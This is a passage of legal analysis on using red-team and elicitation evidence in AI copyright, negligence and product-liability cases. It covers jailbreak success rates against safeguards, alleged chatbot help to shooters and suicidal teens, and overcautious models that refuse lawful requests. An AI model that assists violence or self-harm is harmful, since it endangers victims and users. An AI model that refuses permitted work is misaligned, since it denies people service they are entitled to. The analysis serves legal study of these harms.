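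The lawyers had obtained some of the lyrics from customized versions of ChatGPT, with instructions describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. The court still called the prompts simple. A judge trying to work out what typical users get would have had more reason to ask for the results without those instructions. An appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

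In July 2026 the same court went further, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates songs. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's title, its complete original lyrics and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They made 338 attempts in all, submitting the same prompt from 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". For each song, GEMA then chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. Suno said its customers don't normally use the product like this. GEMA replied that forum posts and social media showed them doing so regularly.

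The court held Suno responsible, partly because the dispute was about the music and the prompts had specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno objected that lyrics largely dictate a tune's rhythm and contour, but this did not persuade the court. The court also reasoned that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the model towards a particular result. This reasoning is convincing about where the tune came from, since a model that had never learned "Atemlos" would be very unlikely to produce it even in 176 attempts. It does not show how often customers get the tune, though, and the best of 176 attempts would be poor evidence of that.

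Suno also cited the California ruling on Anthropic to argue that an output can't infringe if the rights holder asked for it. LG München I replied that the California judge had left this question undecided. In any case, for the training part of its claim, GEMA was using the outputs only as evidence that Suno had copied the songs when it built the model. A plaintiff who uses elicited outputs to prove something the developer did itself doesn't have to show that any customer saw them.

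### Telling realistic examples from contrived ones

If the claim does depend on users, the judge can begin by asking whether someone with an ordinary purpose would type the tester's prompt. There is often evidence on this question. The company's advertising and sample prompts show what it expects customers to ask for, and posts on public forums show some of what they do ask for. Forum posts prove that a practice exists but are a poor guide to how common it is, because people tend to post results that surprised them.

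The judge should also compare the prompt with the output and attribute to the model only what it added. OpenAI's riddle contained nearly everything in the output. The Suno prompts contained all of the lyrics but none of the tune, so the outputs were quite good evidence that the model had memorized the music but no evidence that it had memorized the lyrics. In the worked case, suppose that 10 of the experts' 30 successes came from pasting in a finished scam message and asking the model to correct the spelling. Those 10 show that the model will polish a scam message a criminal already has, and only the other 20 show that it will write one for a criminal who has none.

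A contrived prompt can still be good evidence for the defendant when it fails. According to LG München I, when a group of authors sued Meta over its Llama models, even adversarial prompting, which tries to force a model to reproduce its training data, produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books. If a specialist trying hard can't get more than a sentence or two, ordinary users are very unlikely to be getting whole chapters. A judge can therefore infer what ordinary users get much more safely from an expert's failure than from an expert's success.

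The number of attempts also matters. Seventy-five examples from 80 attempts suggest that customers often get the same output, but 75 from 80,000 do not.

The best evidence of what users did is the record of what they typed and what they got back. In the New York Times litigation, the court has ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Publishers can search such a sample for the text of their own articles. A bank searching for fraud messages would find this harder, because they have no fixed wording. Somebody would have to read the likely conversations and judge what each user was trying to do.

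### Why the test gets harder after discovery

At the pleading stage, as McMahon puts it, the plaintiff needs enough facts "to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" for her claim. An investigator's examples can meet that standard, because they give the court a reason to let her examine the logs.

Once she has had that chance, the same examples are weaker evidence. If she has searched millions of conversations and still has only her investigator's outputs, the judge may reasonably conclude that users seldom or never got them. West was in this situation in *Matthew Bender*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World agrees that McMahon's approach is right for a complaint, but asks whether publishers will need real examples from users at summary judgment. It argues that an investigator's evidence loses most of its value if normal use produces no infringement and only a skilled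 attacker can get any. That seems right if the company kept good records, but a company that deleted its logs, or never kept any, has a weaker case for holding the lack of user examples against the plaintiff.

Direct proof of what each user did isn't always necessary. The music company BMG sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared its songs. BMG's agent, Rightscorp, downloaded about 100,000 complete copies through Cox's service and said it had identified 2.5 million instances of Cox users offering BMG's works for download. The judge found this more than enough evidence to let a jury decide whether users had distributed the songs to others, and the jury inferred that they probably had, as a University of Akron blog post explains.

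This case is not closely comparable to testing a chatbot, though AI companies' opponents might cite it as one in which a tester's own copies were enough. Rightscorp downloaded files that Cox's customers were already offering, so each download was also a record of something a customer had done. A chatbot's output doesn't exist until the tester asks for it. A hundred thousand such outputs would show a great deal about the model, but without some evidence about users, they wouldn't show whether anyone else had asked for the same thing.

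In the worked case, suppose discovery reveals that customers made 3,000 attempts to get a fraud message. If they succeed once in 1,000 attempts, as the ordinary users in the test did, the chance that at least one of them got a usable message is about 95%, which would comfortably meet the civil standard of proof. But the true rate could be as low as 1 in 40,000, and the chance would then be only about 7%. The judge can't tell from the test which figure is closer to the truth. Two or three people could read all 3,000 conversations in a week and find out. They might also learn whether any of the messages went to the customer who is suing, which can't be calculated from the test results.

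## Judging negligence: foreseeable misuse and reasonable care

Suppose the conversation logs show that a customer got a fake bank message from the chatbot and used it to empty a stranger's account. The stranger could sue the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of this kind.

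American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, AI developers owe this general duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Duties to avoid other kinds of harm are narrower. Courts often reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money, which is a problem for the fraud victim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The victim could argue that a model does so when it writes a lie for a fraudster.

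Elicitation evidence helps a plaintiff most in proving foreseeability, because the standard is what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and a reasonable developer tests its product. If an outsider with ordinary skill got the model to write fraud messages in an afternoon, the company's own testers could have done so too, even if the company never saw the outsider's transcript. It matters whether people knew about the outsider's technique before the fraud, since a reasonable company can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of.

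She may hardly need the transcript, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many experts warn of serious misuse and many AI companies acknowledge the possibility, which makes it easier to show that such misuse is foreseeable. A company that forbids bank fraud in its terms and trains its model to refuse it can't easily claim that it didn't foresee bank fraud. The harder arguments are usually about whether the company had to protect this victim and whether it did enough.

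### How broadly to describe the harm

Almost any harm is foreseeable if a lawyer describes it broadly enough, and almost none is if she includes every detail. In the worked case, the possible descriptions run from the useless to the impossible:

| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? | What a tester's transcript adds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will misuse the model | Yes, as with any useful product | Nothing |
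| Some users will get fake bank messages from it and defraud people | Yes, if the model writes such messages without much trouble | A good deal |
| Users will get the messages with one particular jailbreak | Only if competent testing would have found it | A good deal, if the test came before the fraud |
| This customer will defraud this victim in March | Only if the company had learned something about the customer | Nothing |

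Courts tend to use descriptions near the middle when deciding whether a duty exists. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a power company had marked where it was safe to dig, and a man's trenching machine hit one of its buried cables there. The Florida Supreme Court said a duty exists if the defendant's conduct creates a general zone of risk, as careless marking plainly does for people who dig. It treated whether the defendant could foresee the specific injury as a separate question, relevant later to causation. California's courts also look at the general category of conduct and harm when deciding on duty. A developer in either state therefore can't escape a duty just by saying it couldn't have predicted the particular criminal.

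How the foreseeable harm is described also affects what counts as reasonable care. A company can respond to the general risk that some users will commit fraud with better refusals, filters and monitoring, though some fraud will still get through. If it can foresee that a particular customer is about to commit fraud, it can close his account that day. A judge should watch for lawyers who switch between the two descriptions. A plaintiff may prove the general risk with a jailbreak transcript and then argue as though the company had ignored a warning about a particular customer. A defendant may answer a complaint about weak safeguards by saying that it knew nothing about that customer.

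Even a careful judge has some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. A ruling that a harm was unforeseeable may therefore be based on policy, in which case a better test result would not have changed it.

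### Guarding against someone else's crime

Under the traditional rule, nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. If a man in a bar overhears two people planning to rob a shop, he doesn't have to warn the shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper can't sue him for staying silent.

The rule has an exception for special relationships. A hotel must take reasonable care to protect its guests, and a school its pupils. The relationship can also be with the person who commits the crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that if a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect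 that person.

But the traditional rule covers people who merely fail to help. A company whose own conduct made the harm more likely can owe a duty without a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving.

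A plaintiff suing an AI company can therefore make two different accusations. She can allege that the company created a risk because its model made a crime easier or more likely. Or she can allege that the company learned a user was dangerous and told nobody, which usually requires her to show a special relationship. Testing can show what help the model gives to criminals, but not whether the company had learned that a particular user was dangerous.

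Creating a foreseeable risk doesn't always create a duty either. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed shooting victims no duty in marketing and distributing their guns, partly because the connection between maker and shooter was remote. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states have differed widely over gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and say that states could differ over AI too. The comparison with guns favors the developer of a downloadable model more than the operator of a chatbot, because a gun maker can't see what a buyer is doing or take the gun back, while a company that hosts a chatbot can monitor a conversation and end it.

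In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted the argument about creating a risk. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, over her teenage son's suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Judge Conway held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. The ruling was only on a motion to dismiss, and it gives weaker support to claims by victims of a user's crime, because the person who died in this case was the user himself.

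### What reasonable care would have cost

A company that owes a duty doesn't have to prevent every harm. It has to take the precautions that a reasonable company would take, and the best-known way to identify them comes from a case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

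*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should include only the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

In the worked case, suppose that people acting in bad faith ask the chatbot for a fake bank message 200,000 times a year. One in every 100 messages they get leads to a fraud, and the average victim loses $20,000. The company could buy a filter for $400,000 a year that would stop two thirds of the frauds. Whether it should have done so depends on which of the three test results goes into the sum:

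| Success rate used | Messages | Frauds | Yearly loss | Loss the filter would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, safeguards on (3%) | 6,000 | 60 | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Ordinary users, safeguards on (0.1%) | 200 | 2 | $40,000 | About $27,000 |
| Testers, safeguards removed (90%) | 180,000 | 1,800 | $36 million | $24 million |

At the experts' rate, the filter would prevent fraud worth twice its $400,000 cost, so the company was careless not to buy it. At the ordinary users' rate, it would prevent only $27,000 of fraud. The uncertainty in that rate doesn't change the result, because even at the top of the plausible range, 1 in 180, the filter would prevent only about $150,000. The 90% rate is irrelevant to this calculation because the company never offered the public a model without safeguards.

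The filter breaks even at a success rate of 1.5%, so the court has to find out how skilled the bad-faith users are. If some succeed as often as the experts and the rest no more often than ordinary users, the skilled group must make about 48% of the requests before the filter is worth buying, which seems unlikely for petty fraudsters. But if someone posts a jailbreak that works half the time, the filter is worth buying once people use that jailbreak for about 3% of requests. A plaintiff would do better to show that a working jailbreak was circulating on a forum where the company could have seen it than to produce another expert who can break the model.

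These sums leave out the filter's effect on honest customers. A filter that blocks fake security alerts will also block some real ones, along with training material for bank staff and articles warning about scams. If customers lose $600,000 worth of lawful use, the filter's total cost rises to $1 million, which is more than the $800,000 of harm it prevents at the experts' rate. The company was therefore right not to buy it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability for AI partly because it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. But the company has an incentive to exaggerate the lost use, so a judge should ask for evidence of what the filter blocked in a trial run.

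The company may have been right to reject a blunt filter and still be negligent for not using a narrower one. Suppose a narrower filter blocks only messages that combine a bank's name with a link to an unfamiliar address. It costs $200,000, loses $50,000 of lawful use and prevents 15 frauds that would have caused $300,000 in losses. The company should have used this filter, because the losses prevented exceed the total cost of $250,000. A plaintiff needs to identify a particular precaution that would have been worth its cost, and a jailbreak transcript doesn't identify one.

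The benefit of a precaution also depends on what criminals would do without the model. If half the fraudsters whom the first filter stopped would have written the message themselves, the filter prevents 20 frauds instead of 40. Those 20 frauds total $400,000, exactly what the filter costs. Writing a fake bank message isn't difficult, so the share may be higher than half.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and most of the quantities have no agreed figures, especially the harm of a death. Courts often look to industry practice instead. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is a weaker defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios, which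 would have brought them storm warnings, even though most tugs had none. An AI company that is as careful as its competitors has a good argument, but it would lose if all of them had neglected a cheap and obvious precaution.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Elizabeth Mall, a bystander who alleges that the gunman's shots injured her, sued in July. The Florida authorities obtained Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, so neither plaintiff needs a tester to show what output he received.

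In her *Complaint* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months, discussing suicide, earlier school shootings and his own loneliness. He uploaded photographs of guns and asked how to use them. When he asked what time the student union was busiest, ChatGPT allegedly told him weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the shooting, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and it answered. Joshi argues that "any thinking human" would have concluded that he was planning an attack, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to notice this and alert a person.

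OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In another statement, the company described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes (Michigan Public, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). OpenAI later asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI also raised a separate First Amendment defense, to which Joshi has replied (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI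 In Shooting Suit*).

The two sides describe the harm at different levels of generality. OpenAI's argument works well against the charge that it failed to warn anyone about Ikner. Joshi herself alleges that ChatGPT never flagged his conversations for human review, so on her account nobody at OpenAI had reason to read them. The argument is much weaker against the charge that OpenAI released a chatbot that would keep helping a user who showed clear signs of planning an attack. A reasonable developer would expect that a few of its hundreds of millions of users might plan violence, even if it couldn't know which ones.

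Elicitation evidence could help with this second charge. Before April 2025, a red team could have played a lonely student who talks about school shootings one week and asks about crowds the next, to see whether the model connected the two. If the model would have treated them separately, competent testing would have revealed the gap. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Mall alleges that OpenAI had notice of such dangers from internal testing, safety researchers, public reporting and whistleblowers. To prove this, she would need to find a test resembling Ikner's conversations and establish when it was run. She also quotes an OpenAI statement that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", but it was published in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so she would have to show that the company had found the weakness before then.

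Joshi would still have to show that a reasonable company would have closed the gap. Her list of precautions includes software that detects signs of risk across conversations, and human moderators who could decide whether to involve the police. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning a mass shooting. A detector that catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users would flag about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be planning a shooting.

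If each case takes ten minutes to read, five full-time reviewers could get through them all in a year, which is a trivial cost for a chance to stop even one shooting. Reporting all 50,000 people to the police would be far more of a burden, both on the police and on the people reported. On these figures, it would be much easier to call a company careless for failing to review the conversations than for failing to report the people. But this depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one user in 100, the company would need about 500 reviewers, and they would be reading the private conversations of 5 million innocent people.

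### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the account, but she opened a second one, which the company says it did not learn of until after the shooting.

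The plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI did not call the police in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing earlier press reports, says that staff debated calling and decided against it. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Survivors call this a "conscious decision" not to warn (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology is some evidence that OpenAI could have made the call, but it doesn't settle whether the law required the company to do so.

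OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and its lawyers argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December it challenged the claims themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argued that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person, which is an argument against extending *Tarasoff*.

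OpenAI has reasonable grounds for resisting the comparison with a therapist. A therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to judge which threats are serious. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or say things they don't mean, and a duty to report them could send police to many innocent people's homes. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's own systems had already flagged this user and its own staff had discussed calling the police, so they are not asking it to assess every user. It also matters whether she had threatened anyone identifiable, such as the pupils of a particular school, which may be clear from the logs. On 3 December Judge Corley refused to keep the logs entirely sealed, though she allowed narrow redactions and left a dispute over the complete logs for later. She has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a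 duty.

OpenAI also says in its defense that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but a court would also need to know how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. The refusals can also help the plaintiffs, because that many refused requests gave OpenAI reason to look at her account. If many of them came from the second account, the plaintiffs could argue that a reasonable company would have found that account.

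OpenAI's staff knew far more about the user in the Tumbler Ridge case than in the Florida case. In Florida they may have known that the model would answer questions about guns and crowds, but on Joshi's account they had never looked at Ikner's conversations. In Tumbler Ridge they had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, although the shooting came eight months later, after Van Rootselaar had opened a new one. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may have the stronger case on the facts, but their claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends on a special relationship, which knowledge alone does not create. The man in the bar has no such relationship, even though he knows exactly who is going to rob the shop. Joshi can allege that OpenAI's product made the attack more likely, which requires neither a special relationship nor proof that OpenAI had heard of Ikner. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs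 can make the same allegation about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and if they do, a red team's findings become relevant again.

### Section 230

AI companies may have another defense even if they were careless. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social media company over another user's post. OpenAI invoked Section 230 in November 2025 against the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*.

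Joshi tries to answer the defense in advance by arguing that ChatGPT is not a passive store of other people's information, and that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating what ChatGPT tells users. The law does not protect a company for information it helped to create. Her argument seems strong for text the model composed, but weaker for text it merely repeated. In the worked case, 10 of the experts' 30 successes began with a scam message the tester had pasted in, so the company could say that the user provided the harmful part.

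Section 230 may be less of an obstacle to a claim that a company should have warned someone. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims, because her claim did not treat the company as a publisher. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could cite this ruling, though the website had learned about the men from an outside source, whereas OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar from what she typed.

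### Should a malfunction be enough?

A model can also cause harm that no user wanted. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. In their view, this was at least arguably foreseeable, even though neither the user nor the developer predicted it. That seems right, since developers know that models sometimes pursue goals in ways nobody intended, and so should expect failures of this general kind. But that expectation is too general to show a developer what to do, and a plaintiff who proves that *some* misbehavior was foreseeable has done little to prove carelessness.

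Hindsight makes that progress look greater than it is. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Most who judged before any flood thought the risk too small to justify the cost, but most who learned that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not paying. Elicitation evidence can make this bias worse, because a tester who has read about a crime knows exactly what to ask. The judge should ask whether a competent team, working through hundreds of possible misuses before release, would have tried this one.

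Developers who fear such verdicts may make their models refuse too much. Questions about loading a shotgun come mostly from people who hunt or shoot at targets, and a company can deny them all a useful answer without losing much money. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the Garcia ruling, Goldman expects the ruling to encourage more suits. He thinks plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that early wins may give them false hope. False hope seems likelier for negligence claims, because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss still has to prove carelessness.

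Ramakrishnan would make this easier for some plaintiffs. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability law, a driver whose steering wheel comes off in a new car can get her case to a jury without identifying the faulty part, because that doesn't normally happen unless the car is defective. He proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model's behavior closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

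The model that hacks bank accounts on its own would be an obvious case for this rule, unlike a model that writes a scam message on an expert's thirty-third attempt, since nobody can legitimately expect safeguards to withstand every attack. Even in the obvious case, the comparison with cars is imperfect. A steering wheel that comes off is good evidence of a mistake because careful manufacturers hardly ever produce one, but careful AI developers still produce models that misbehave. A better argument for the rule is that the developer has the test results and logs that would show whether it was careful, and the threat of a jury gives it a reason to disclose them.

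The Florida shooting would be a difficult case under this proposal. Florida's attorney general, who has opened a criminal investigation, said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder. But a person who tells a student when the cafeteria is busiest commits no crime unless she knows why he is asking. To decide whether ChatGPT's behavior resembled a crime, a court would have to read the conversations in full and determine when a human reader would have understood what Ikner was planning.

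## Judging product defect

A careful developer can still lose a product liability case, because a defect claim depends on whether the product was too dangerous when the company sold it, while negligence depends on how the company behaved. The plaintiff often doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger. A test run after her injury can therefore help her, even though it is poor evidence of what the company knew before. She only has to show that the tester used the version that injured her, or one that behaved the same way.

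The test for a defective product can differ little from the test for negligence, because one common version weighs a design's risks against its benefits, much as Learned Hand did in the barge case. Product liability mainly compensates people for physical injuries and property damage, so the fraud victim in the worked case, who lost only money, would usually need another claim. But the same weighing of risks and benefits would apply to a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, so we can still use the numbers from the worked case to illustrate it.

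### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts developed these rules for objects such as cars and water heaters, and they generally refuse to apply them to words and ideas. When a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, a federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the alleged harm came from the ideas in it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the leading ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. The defendants argued that the Character.AI app was a service. Judge Conway distinguished Garcia's complaints about content, such as what the chatbot characters had told her son about sex and suicide, from her complaints about design. Garcia alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude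 indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

If a plaintiff offers only a transcript of harmful output, the developer can reply that her complaint is about ideas. Her case is stronger if she connects the words to a design choice, for instance by showing what the app wrote to a tester who gave his age as 14 and that the app had no age check. Conway accepted a connection of this kind, reasoning that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. But a developer shapes a model's words by training it, so a lawyer can describe almost any bad answer as a design defect, and a later court may want a stricter rule.

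George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes a journalist who called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". This seems premature, because Conway was only deciding a motion to dismiss, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as part of a trend, which is better supported, since courts had already begun to examine the design of social media platforms in the same way.

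The main 2026 rulings in the cases against OpenAI have been about procedure. In February the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined a group of suits for joint handling. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve, in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but Seeborg said the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Neither order settles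 whether ChatGPT is a product or has a defect.

A federal court in Florida may give a more direct ruling. In October OpenAI asked it to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one".

### Two tests for a defective design

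If one car in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked axle, that car has a manufacturing defect. Chatbots rarely have this kind of defect, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same model. Plaintiffs usually claim instead that the design is defective, and courts have two main tests for that claim.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect when using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their California suit over his suicide, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A tester's transcript is good evidence of such a defect if the prompts are ones an ordinary customer might type. For example, most parents would not expect a chatbot to encourage a girl who hears voices to go off into the woods.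 The transcript is weaker evidence if the tester spent a day defeating the chatbot's safeguards, because someone who does that has little reason to be surprised when they fail.

OpenAI replied to the Raines that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). That doesn't settle whether ChatGPT met customers' expectations, because a customer might reasonably expect a chatbot not to discuss suicide methods with a suicidal boy after giving him a helpline number.

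The California Supreme Court has limited this test to products that ordinary people can judge from experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it held that jurors couldn't use it to decide how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision. An AI company could argue that jurors likewise don't know how long a model should withstand an expert's attack, though that argument is much weaker when a chatbot coaches a child through a suicide.

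The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. In many states, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the risk without making the product too expensive or sacrificing too much of its usefulness. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must instead prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test and did not require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design, though they may still offer one as evidence. The same transcript could therefore be enough for a jury in Florida but not in a state that requires an alternative.

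### Whether an obtainable harmful output is a defect

Testers can get harmful output from almost every capable model, so if that were enough to prove a defect, almost all capable models would be defective. That standard would also ignore the models' benefits, since banks can also use the ability to write a convincing bank message.

As in a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also identify a change that the developer should have made. In the worked case, the narrower filter for bank messages with unfamiliar links would be a good candidate because it prevents more loss than it costs.

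The plaintiff's expert should test the proposed filter on both harmful and legitimate requests. Suppose it stops 20 of the red team's 30 successful attacks. That result means little by itself, because a filter that blocked everything would stop all 30. But if the filter also blocks only 40 of 10,000 real bank alerts and training documents, the plaintiff has strong evidence of a safer design. She has less to prove for the few outputs that have no lawful use, such as sexual images of children, because blocking them doesn't affect honest users unless the filter also blocks lawful outputs.

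### When a rival model is good evidence

A rival that resists the same attacks may be the most persuasive evidence that a safer design was feasible, because somebody has already built it. But rivals can resist for different reasons. In the worked case, suppose the same experts test three of the company's competitors, and also send each model 1,000 lawful requests about bank messages:

| Model | Expert successes in 1,000, safeguards on | Successes in 1,000, safeguards removed | Lawful requests refused in 1,000 |
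|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 30 | 900 | 20 |
| Better-protected rival | 3 | 900 | 25 |
| Overcautious rival | 3 | 900 | 300 |
| Less capable rival | 3 | 90 | 20 |

The experts got only three usable messages from each of the three rivals, but only the better-protected rival is good evidence against the company. It writes as well as the company's model, is ten times harder to break, and refuses just five more lawful requests per 1,000. The overcautious rival gets the same result by refusing almost a third of its honest customers. The less capable rival produces fewer scams because it is bad at writing them. Its safeguards are no better than the company's, since about 3% of the messages each model can write get past its safeguards.

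The experts must also have tried equally hard to break each model. If they spent a week designing an attack on the company's model and then pasted the same prompts into a rival model, they tested only whether that attack transfers. A different attack might have worked on the rival within an hour. The rival's design must also have been available when the company sold its own model. A model released a year later may be better only because the whole industry has improved.

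### Misuse and removed safeguards

Makers have to design for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A car's design, for example, has to allow for rear-end collisions. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI cited "misuse" of ChatGPT in its defense against the Raines. Even if Adam Raine broke the terms of use, this would not help OpenAI much on the question of defect, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal. A plaintiff has a harder case when a user deliberately commits a crime against someone else, since courts are more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for what a criminal chose to do.

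A user who removes the safeguards may also have changed the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker reached through it and injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not responsible for the alteration, even if it was foreseeable. The maker of a downloadable model could rely on this ruling if a third party trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, though some other states hold makers responsible for foreseeable alterations. A plaintiff could reply that the safeguard was poorly designed from the start if it was so easy to remove.

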